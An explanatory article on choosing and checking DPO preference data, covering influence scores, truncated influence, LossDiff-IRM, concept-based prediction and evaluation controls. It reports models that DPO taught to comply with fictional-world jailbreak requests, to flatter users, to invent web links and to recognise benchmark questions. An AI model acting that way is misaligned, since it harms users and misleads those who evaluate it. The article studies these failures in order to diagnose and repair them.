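Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, compared the plain dot product with a version that approximates the Hessian, using a reward model built from Llama 3.2 1B and about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. The dot product was better at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30% of pairs ranked most helpful by the dot product lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by the Hessian-based estimate left it at about 56%.

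Using the dot product to choose harmful pairs for removal did no better than removing pairs at random. Removing the worst 10% according to the fuller estimate raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suspect that curvature matters more for harmful pairs. However, the two methods largely agreed on which pairs were worst, so it is hard to see why their results would really differ.

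The theory also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Neither holds for language models, and Zhu and Cangelosi cite studies in which influence estimates disagreed with the results of retraining. More elaborate estimates can do well. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2 without each of 50 text sequences in turn. A method that follows the optimiser through the whole run predicted the ranking of these effects with a correlation of 0.845. The test used one pass of continued pre-training on 512 sequences, and nobody has published a comparable check for DPO on a large model.

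### Why the middle third did best

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data* tested whether training on high-influence pairs helps. It took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, and trained Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B with DPO for five epochs. After each epoch, it scored every training pair with the dot product, split the pairs into thirds and continued training from that checkpoint on each third separately.

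- With the lowest third, test loss rose and the average test margin fell below zero.
- With the highest third, test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing.
- With the middle third, test loss fell steadily and the margin grew.

The mean margin and the mean loss can rise together, even though a larger margin means a lower loss on any single pair. If two pairs both have a margin of 1, the mean loss is 0.31. If one margin climbs to 6 and the other drops to −1, the mean margin rises to 2.5, but the mean loss doubles to 0.66. This happened with the highest third because the model had overfitted to a few pairs at the expense of many others.

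The paper therefore proposes truncated influence, which keeps only pairs whose scores lie between a lower and an upper cut-off. It attributes the failure of high scores to noise from annotator disagreement, which makes the validation gradient an imperfect measure. Its formal argument shows that such noise weakens the correlation between estimated and true influence. But this alone is no reason to prefer pairs with middling scores to those with the highest. If the noise is random, the highest-scoring pairs should still have the highest true influence on average, only by a smaller amount.

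A more likely reason is that influence describes the effect of one small training step. Pairs in the top third all push the model in similar directions, and hundreds of steps that way can move it beyond the region where the estimate holds. The middle third also contains many pairs the model has already learned, so training on it may disturb the model less.

Rescoring during training may avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on general instructions, with dialogue summaries as the target, and dropped the lower-scoring half of every batch before each update. Perplexity on the target, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, ended at 5.11 instead of 6.31. This was supervised fine-tuning rather than preference optimisation, but it shows that selecting high-scoring examples can help when the scores are up to date.

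### Why a pair can help one model and harm another

Every factor in the DPO formula depends on the model. The weight depends on what the model has already learned, $\delta$ on how it represents the two answers, and the validation direction on which held-out pairs it still gets wrong.

A pair that marks a detailed answer as better than a brief one helps a model that writes too tersely, because most of that model's validation errors come from undervaluing detail. The same pair hurts a model that already overrates length, because its remaining errors are mostly on pairs in which the shorter answer is better. In the two-parameter example, pair A would score −0.004 instead of 0.0175 if the validation direction were (−0.5, 0.2).

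The published evidence that a pair rejected for one model would help another is indirect. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data* found that the sets of pairs selected for different models overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families, which shows that the scores vary but not that the rejected pairs would help another model. Gao and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they found that a 7B model did better with its own difficulty ranking than with a 3B model's. A trainer who changes the starting model should still recompute the scores.

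### Two cheap substitutes

Computing exact scores for the 5,000 pairs on one H100 GPU took 3 hours 17 minutes with Qwen3 0.6B and almost 10 hours with Llama 3.2 1B. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* proposes two measures that need no gradients.

The first, loss difference, requires a second model, made by training the current one on the validation set. It is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under the second:

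$$\text{LossDiff}(d) = \ell(\theta;d)-\ell(\theta_{\text{val}};d)$$

If the second model is one gradient step away, so that $\theta_{\text{val}}=\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\text{val}}$, this difference is approximately $\eta$ times the influence. In practice the second model is trained for many steps, which makes the relation looser. The correlation between loss difference and influence was 0.77 on Qwen3 0.6B.

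The other substitute is the implicit margin, which doesn't use the validation set. Its correlation with influence reached 0.67 on Llama 3.2 1B early in training but had dropped to 0.06 by the fifth epoch. The formula suggests why the correlation drops. Early on, a negative margin often marks a pair that contradicts the general pattern. After several epochs, the model has fitted most of its training pairs, so a high margin no longer indicates that a pair agrees with the validation set.

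The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures. Scoring took 2 minutes for Qwen and 5 for Llama, roughly 100 times faster than exact influence, although those times exclude training the second model. The paper compared the substitutes with exact truncated influence in full training runs only for Pythia 410M, where the pairs they selected worked about as well.

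The headline result is an average improvement in win rate of 13.58% over training on all the data, with 52% to 64% of the pairs. This is a relative figure. Averaged over five models, two training methods and three benchmarks, the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model rose from 67.5% to 76.7%, a gain of about 9 percentage points. With DPO, the win rates on AlpacaEval prompts were:

| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Reward-model filter | LossDiff-IRM |
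|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.4 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 63.9 | 64.1 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 66.2 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia 410M | 73.5 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

The subsets in each row are the same size, so the gain over random selection is evidence for the rule. The lead over the reward-model filter is smaller, at 2 to 6 points, and that filter used an old reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters. On Qwen3 8B, selecting by alignment potential, the measure that combines both margins, did about as well as LossDiff-IRM. The paper's "length-controlled" win rates control for length only by telling the judge to ignore it.

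Loss difference seems to account for most of the improvement. Used alone on Llama 3.1 8B, it gave 84.4% on AlpacaEval, while the implicit margin alone gave 77.3%, slightly below the full dataset. Llama trained only on the discarded "low-quality" pairs still beat its starting point in 61% of comparisons, so those pairs were less harmful than the term suggests.

### Predicting behaviour from concepts

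Influence gives each pair a number but doesn't identify what the pair teaches. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, instead look for concepts that separate chosen answers from rejected ones, and predict that DPO will strengthen or weaken those concepts (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026, *Anatomy of Post-Training*).

They find the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a small set of active features drawn from tens of thousands. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a refusal or a table. Features that tend to be active together form clusters, 814 in all. The main analysis then has three steps:

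1. Group the preference pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen.
2. For each pair and feature cluster, take the share of features active in the chosen answer minus the share active in the rejected one.
3. Compare the average of this difference inside a group with the average outside it.

Suppose a cluster has four refusal features, and one is active in the chosen answer and three in the rejected one. The pair scores −0.5. If pairs about crime fiction average −0.4 and all others average 0.05, the group's score is −0.45. This predicts that DPO will make the model refuse less often when asked for crime fiction.

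To test such predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the roughly 260,000 preference pairs in Dolci, the data behind the Olmo 3 models. The predicted change in each cluster explained 90% of the variation in the actual change in the model's answers after DPO. A second analysis, which groups pairs by the concepts in the prompt, explained 58%, partly because many of its groups each contain only about 0.1% of the data. Both tests used prompts from Dolci and measured the outcome with the same kind of features used to make the prediction, so they provide little evidence about how the model behaves on unfamiliar prompts.

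Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* found many pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests. In one example, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks a rogue AI to find a drug dealer there. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, models complied with more harmful requests than before, including a 70B Llama trained on the Tulu 3 pairs instead of Dolci. General benchmark scores rose at the same time, so a trainer checking only those would have missed the increase in harmful compliance.

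### Repairing the data or the loss

Goodfire describes the result of its repairs as better safety and better performance from a "debugged dataset". In the paper, the most consistent repair changes the loss instead of the data. Reward shaping measures how strongly each answer expresses an unwanted concept and adds the difference, $\Delta s$, to the implicit margin:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\lambda\,\Delta s\big)$$

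Suppose the concept is compliance with harmful requests, and the chosen answer in a pair complies while the rejected one refuses. If $\lambda\,\Delta s = 2$ before training, the pair's weight drops from 0.50 to 0.12, because the concept already accounts for the preference. For a pair in which the chosen answer refuses, $\lambda\,\Delta s$ might be −2, and the weight rises to 0.88. Filtering can only remove pairs of the first kind, while shaping also increases the weight of the second kind.

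Across models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without making the model refuse harmless ones. It kept much of the accuracy gained from DPO, and a larger $\lambda$ improved safety further but reduced accuracy somewhat. Adding a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model associates that behaviour with the prompt, did not consistently improve safety.

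Narrower problems were harder to fix. DPO on Dolci also taught Llama 3.1 8B to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound physics questions, to invent web links on sensitive topics, to recognise benchmark questions, and to write fan fiction in which flatulence kills fish. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering out the fan fiction pairs didn't stop DPO from strengthening that behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger set of similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data, and suspect that other preference pairs amplified what the model had learned there.

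### Limits of a score for each pair

The fan fiction case illustrates a general weakness of scoring pairs individually. A behaviour can have many sources, and a group's effect is not the sum of its members' scores. In the two-parameter example, pair A scores 0.0175 before the model has learned it and 0.0042 afterwards. Ten copies of A would all rank near the top, although the later copies add little. Leave-one-out effects err in the opposite direction, since removing one of ten copies changes almost nothing even if removing all ten would matter a lot. The experiment with thirds shows the same problem, because the highest third had the largest total influence but gave worse results than the middle third.

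**The validation set** determines which training pairs count as helpful, but random errors in its labels do little harm. With 40% of the validation labels flipped, LossDiff-IRM gave Llama 3.1 8B a win rate of 80.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 78.4% for training on the full dataset. If margins are near zero, flipping a random share $r$ of labels multiplies the expected validation gradient by $1-2r$. At 40%, the expected gradient is a fifth as long but points the same way, so the ranking of pairs is largely unchanged if the validation set is large.

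A consistent bias is more dangerous because it changes the direction. The fictional jailbreaks would probably score as helpful against held-out pairs from Dolci, since those pairs reward the same compliance. Catching them would require a separate validation set in which refusing is the better answer.

The scores also depend on the checkpoint used to compute them. Weights and gradients change during training, so a ranking computed after one epoch may not suit the next. Methods that follow the whole run reduce this problem but need far more computation. Better software is making this computation practical. Liu and colleagues ran several gradient-based methods on a 110-billion-parameter model using four GPUs.

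Finally, influence predicts a change in loss, but held-out loss predicted chat performance poorly in Mahadik and colleagues' DPO runs. Even a perfect estimate of influence could therefore select pairs that barely improve the model's responses. The win rates for LossDiff-IRM are better evidence, but they come from judges assessing responses to open-ended prompts and don't show whether selection preserved skills such as mathematics.

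Influence scores are therefore safer for finding groups of pairs to inspect than for discarding pairs one by one. A trainer could score a few thousand pairs against two validation sets, one for the intended gain and one for an ability that must not decline, and read the pairs scored as helping the first but hurting the second. Comparing a model retrained without that group to one retrained without a random group of the same size would show whether the group caused the decline in the second ability.

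## Checking the gain and finding where it came from

A DPO run usually ends with a lower loss, a larger margin and a better benchmark score, but none of these shows that the model now writes better answers or that the preference pairs caused any improvement. The easiest check is to read the model's answers. After that, a trainer can compare results on the same groups of prompts before and after training, estimate how much of the change would have appeared without training, and do control runs.

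### Large margins, unchanged answers

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests with DPO. In the second attempt, the chosen answers were refusals and the rejected ones were harmful answers from the model itself. After 153 steps with a beta of 0.1, the model separated nearly all the training pairs correctly, with an implicit margin of 1.03. Yet it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and apparently none of four requests from its own training set. Menezes and colleagues tested the DPO update without merging it into the model's weights, so rounding can't have erased it. The test could still have missed a small change, because a model that refuses 10% of harmful requests has a 19% chance of refusing none of 16.

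The margin compares the probabilities of two fixed texts. To compute it, software feeds the model each text and records the probability of every token given the correct tokens before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. *What Broke & Why* warns beginners not to confuse accuracy under teacher forcing with generation accuracy, for which the model must write the whole answer unaided. The two can differ because a model may continue a refusal well when given its opening words but never start one itself.

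The reported figures show how this can happen. The chosen answers had an implicit reward of 0.85, so at a beta of 0.1 their log-probability rose by 8.5 nats, which makes a refusal about 4,900 times as likely as before. If that increase is spread evenly over a 40-token refusal, each token gains 0.21 nats, and the first token becomes only 24% more likely. A model that used to open with that token 1% of the time now does so 1.2% of the time, and with greedy decoding it still complies every time. Menezes and colleagues similarly attribute their result to a strong tendency to comply, a small dataset and the decisive role of the first token.

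In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, a positive implicit reward for the chosen answer was the better guide for choosing checkpoints. It does not guarantee a gain either, since here the reward was clearly positive and the answers stayed the same.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that the opening tokens matter most. They cut UltraFeedback answers off at various points and let models complete them. Even after short openings, completions of the chosen answers were better than completions of the rejected ones, and the lead grew more slowly as the openings got longer. DPO gives those early tokens no extra weight, so they shorten the longer answer in each pair to match the shorter one before training. This raised the length-controlled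 win rate of a Llama 3 8B model on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.9% to 28.4%. But shortening also removes the length difference between the two answers, so the gain can't all be credited to better openings.

Supervised fine-tuning can fail in the same way. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) fine-tuned a medical image model on short answers. The loss per token on the correct answers fell from 4.37 to 0.38, but the share of training questions the model answered exactly right also fell, from 56.6% to 2.3%. Its first words were right 72% of the time, but it then kept adding items to a list and rarely produced an end marker. Reading a few outputs would have revealed this problem.

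### Following prompts by starting success rate

An average gain can come from very different prompts. To find out which prompts improved, a trainer can sample several answers to each held-out prompt from the starting model, group the prompts by how many of those answers are correct, and track each group through training.

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained three Qwen models to solve reasoning problems by writing programs for Z3, a logic solver. The models first learned from a stronger model's successful attempts, through supervised fine-tuning. DPO then taught them to prefer those attempts to failed or poorly supported ones. Each model tried 7,254 problems four times. The table groups the problems by the untrained model's results and gives the outcome after both stages of training:

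| Model | Never solved | Now solved at least once | Sometimes solved | Now solved every time | Always solved | Still solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 215 | 95.8% | 2,379 | 86.7% | 4,660 | 96.5% |
| 9B | 41 | 78.0% | 970 | 78.7% | 6,243 | 96.2% |
| 27B | 13 | 92.3% | 153 | 71.9% | 7,088 | 99.3% |

The percentages for never-solved problems look impressive partly because one correct attempt counts as solving the problem. Subtracting from the 4B model's overall score implies that it now solves roughly 90 of those 215 problems every time, along with about 2,060 of the sometimes-solved ones. So over 95% of the problems it newly solves every time were ones it could already solve on some attempts. The 27B model had only 153 sometimes-solved problems, so it had much less to gain.

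Percentages can also make losses among the always-solved problems look small, because that group is so large. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the 27B model solved 54% of its sometimes-solved problems every time, a gain of 82 problems. But it failed at least once on 1.8% of the always-solved problems, a loss of 128, so the share of all problems it solved every time fell by 0.6 percentage points. After DPO, the gain was 110 problems and the loss was 50.

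The table starts from the untrained model, so it can't separate DPO's contribution from that of supervised fine-tuning. The 4B model solved 64.1% of problems on all four attempts before training, 89.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 91.7% after DPO. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from supervised fine-tuning. Basing the groups on the fine-tuned model's results would isolate the effect of DPO.

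### Gains that appear without training

A prompt with a true success rate of 10% has a 43% chance of yielding no correct answers in eight samples, so about 430 out of 1,000 such prompts would appear unsolved. With eight new samples per prompt, the same model would solve about 245 of those 430 at least once, and their average measured success rate would rise from 0% to 10% without any training. Conversely, 43% of prompts with a true rate of 90% start with a perfect score and then seem to get worse. This regression to the mean distorts the results for each group but not the average over all prompts, where good and bad luck balance out.

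Ganguly and colleagues also drew 16 attempts per problem from the untrained 4B model on 180 problems, which makes it possible to estimate the size of the effect. The model failed all of four attempts on 15.2% of the problems and all of eight on 11.3%. If $p$ is a problem's success rate, the share of never-solved problems that four new attempts would solve at least once is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^8]}{\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^4]} = 1-\frac{0.113}{0.152} = 0.26$$

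The same reasoning gives the other two rows:

| First four attempts | Result counted | Four new attempts, no training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None correct | At least one correct | 26% | 95.8% |
| Some correct | All correct | 30% | 86.7% |
| All correct | All correct | 65% | 96.5% |

The 180 problems were harder than the full set, so the last two columns are not strictly comparable, but chance explains only a small part of the gains. The bottom row, which covers the always-solved problems, changes most. The trained model failed 3.5% of these, but the untrained model would itself have failed about a third of such problems, or around a fifth according to a beta distribution fitted to the easier full set. On balance, training therefore made the model more reliable even on these problems, rather than making it forget them.

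Using separate samples for grouping and measuring removes this bias. A trainer draws one set of answers from the starting model to assign prompts to groups, a second set from the same model to measure each group's starting rate, and a third set from the trained model. In the example above, the 430 prompts would have a rate of 10% in the second set. If training had changed nothing, they would also have a rate of 10% in the third, so the measured gain would be zero. Swapping the roles of the first two sets and averaging the results makes better use of the samples. The group names remain approximate, because the model can solve some "never-solved" prompts but happened to fail on them in the grouping sample.

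Prompts in the middle groups can improve or get worse, and many do so by chance. If prompts have a true success rate of 50% and are sampled eight times before training and eight times after, the measured rate moves by at least 50 percentage points for 7.7% of them even if the model hasn't changed. The number of prompts that improved is hard to interpret without the number that got worse. If each prompt has one graded answer from each model, McNemar's test compares these two counts. With 30 gains and 10 losses, a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time.

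Two models with the same number of failures can also fail on completely different examples. When Menezes and colleagues compared their final model with a competitor, each wrongly refused 17 of 184 harmless requests, with no overlap between the two sets.

### An early version for preference pairs

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LIONs*, used plots to make a similar diagnosis for pairs instead of prompts. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO and took a fixed set of unseen pairs. For each pair, they compared the gap between the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers before and after training. Three of their runs, with win rates from a modified version of Arena-Hard, looked like this:

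| Run | Win rate | Test loss | Implicit margin | Reward accuracy | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 10.7 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 69% | Small gains on all kinds of pairs |
| Best | 14.8 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 66% | Larger gains on all kinds of pairs |
| Overtrained | 13.2 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 57% | Large gains on misranked pairs, losses on others |

None of the three training metrics would have identified the best run. Loss and accuracy were best for the undertrained model, and the margin was largest for the overtrained one. The plots show that the largest margin was misleading because the overtrained model had improved on pairs it used to rank wrongly but got worse on pairs it used to rank correctly.

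Computing the probability of a fixed text involves no sampling, so these plots avoid the regression to the mean that affects success rates. But they show how a model ranks existing answers, not what it writes, and the interpretation of their shapes is based on a few runs of one small model.

### Control runs

Even a real change in behaviour may have little to do with the pairs or with the comparisons in them. Six controls cover the usual alternatives:

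| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random subset of equal size | Any pairs would have worked as well |
| Supervised training on the chosen answers alone | The model needed good examples, not comparisons |
| Several seeds | One run was lucky |
| Length-controlled judging | The judge rewarded a change in length |
| Second judge | The model learned one judge's taste |
| Capability test | The gain came at the cost of other abilities |

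Random subsets are often hard to beat. Of the five selection methods Yu and colleagues tried with 10,000 pairs, only one did at least as well as random choice on both benchmarks. Any group of pairs selected using influence scores should also be compared with a random subset.

**Supervised training on the chosen answers** can produce a gain that seems to come from DPO. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise news articles, with a larger model's summaries as the chosen answers. A judge preferred the untrained model's summaries to the human reference 16.0% of the time. This rose to 83.4% after supervised training on the chosen summaries, then fell to 78.5% after DPO. Someone who saw only the first and last figures would credit DPO with a gain of more than 60 points, although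 it lowered the win rate by 4.9 points. With Olmo 3 7B, DPO added about 2 points.

In *Sequent-Prover*, the 4B model solved hard problems on all four attempts about as often after more supervised training (44.0%) as after DPO with the same compute (43.9%). Average accuracy was higher with DPO (60.3% against 59.1%), but a gap that small could be noise on 1,000 problems.

The supervised run has to be a fair comparison for DPO. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on the original GSM8K solutions, and its accuracy dropped from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training on the model's own correct solutions instead raised it to 94.6%. If the chosen answers come from elsewhere, DPO may beat the supervised run simply because imitating those answers disrupts the model's own way of reasoning.

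The choice of measure can also favour DPO. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports 72.7% accuracy in ranking pairs of legal answers for DPO, and 60.3% for supervised training with the same data and training budget. Ranking accuracy is close to what DPO optimises, and it is the right test for a model used to rank answers but not for one used to write them.

Training with **several seeds** shows how much scores vary between runs, but it doesn't measure uncertainty from the test set. The legal model scored between 71.6% and 72.7% with three seeds, but the test had only 373 pairs, so the 95% interval for each score was about 9 points wide. Comparing DPO with the supervised model from the same seed also helps, because a lucky starting checkpoint then doesn't count as a gain from DPO. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains models to describe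 internal activity in words, made this comparison with five seeds and found an average gain of 0.089 on its main score, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

Length-controlled judging can reverse a result. When Xiao and colleagues applied their shortening method to an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, its answers were a fifth shorter than with ordinary DPO. The length-controlled win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the raw win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2% and the Arena-Hard score from 36.3% to 29.1%. Reporting both win rates and the average length lets readers see how much the result depends on the length correction.

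**A second judge** is most useful when the first may miss something. Karouzos and colleagues trained two DPO models on preferences from an engineering forum and tested them on cooking questions. The fine-tuning data for one model also included cooking answers. That model had the lower win rate under the standard judge (58.8% against 61.5%), but the higher one under a judge prompted to penalise engineering-style answers (60.9% against 57.6%). Using a judge from another model family is a stronger test than changing the instructions, because the new judge is less likely to share the first one's biases.

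Judges can also refuse to score an answer. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge declined to score two of six safety prompts regardless of the answer, so the averages in eight earlier reports were based on only four scores, with no note of the omission. Reports should give the number of scored answers alongside every win rate.

**Capability tests** should cover what the judge can't detect. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports an extreme case, noted earlier, in which a model kept a high win rate while nearly all its answers were empty. In Karouzos and colleagues' safety experiments, 95.6% of Olmo 3 7B's answers to prompts about violence passed a moderation filter after supervised training. Adding DPO lowered that to 63.1%.

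About 10% of the news summariser's outputs followed one template that began with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries. A simple count of repeated openings can reveal this pattern, which a judge that reads one summary at a time can't detect.

A model's confidence needs to be tested separately from its accuracy. Xie and colleagues found that supervised training cut the average gap between Qwen3 4B's confidence and its accuracy from 16.3 to 3.4 percentage points, while DPO made its confidence less reliable. A model can therefore become more accurate while its confidence becomes a worse guide to when it is likely to be wrong.
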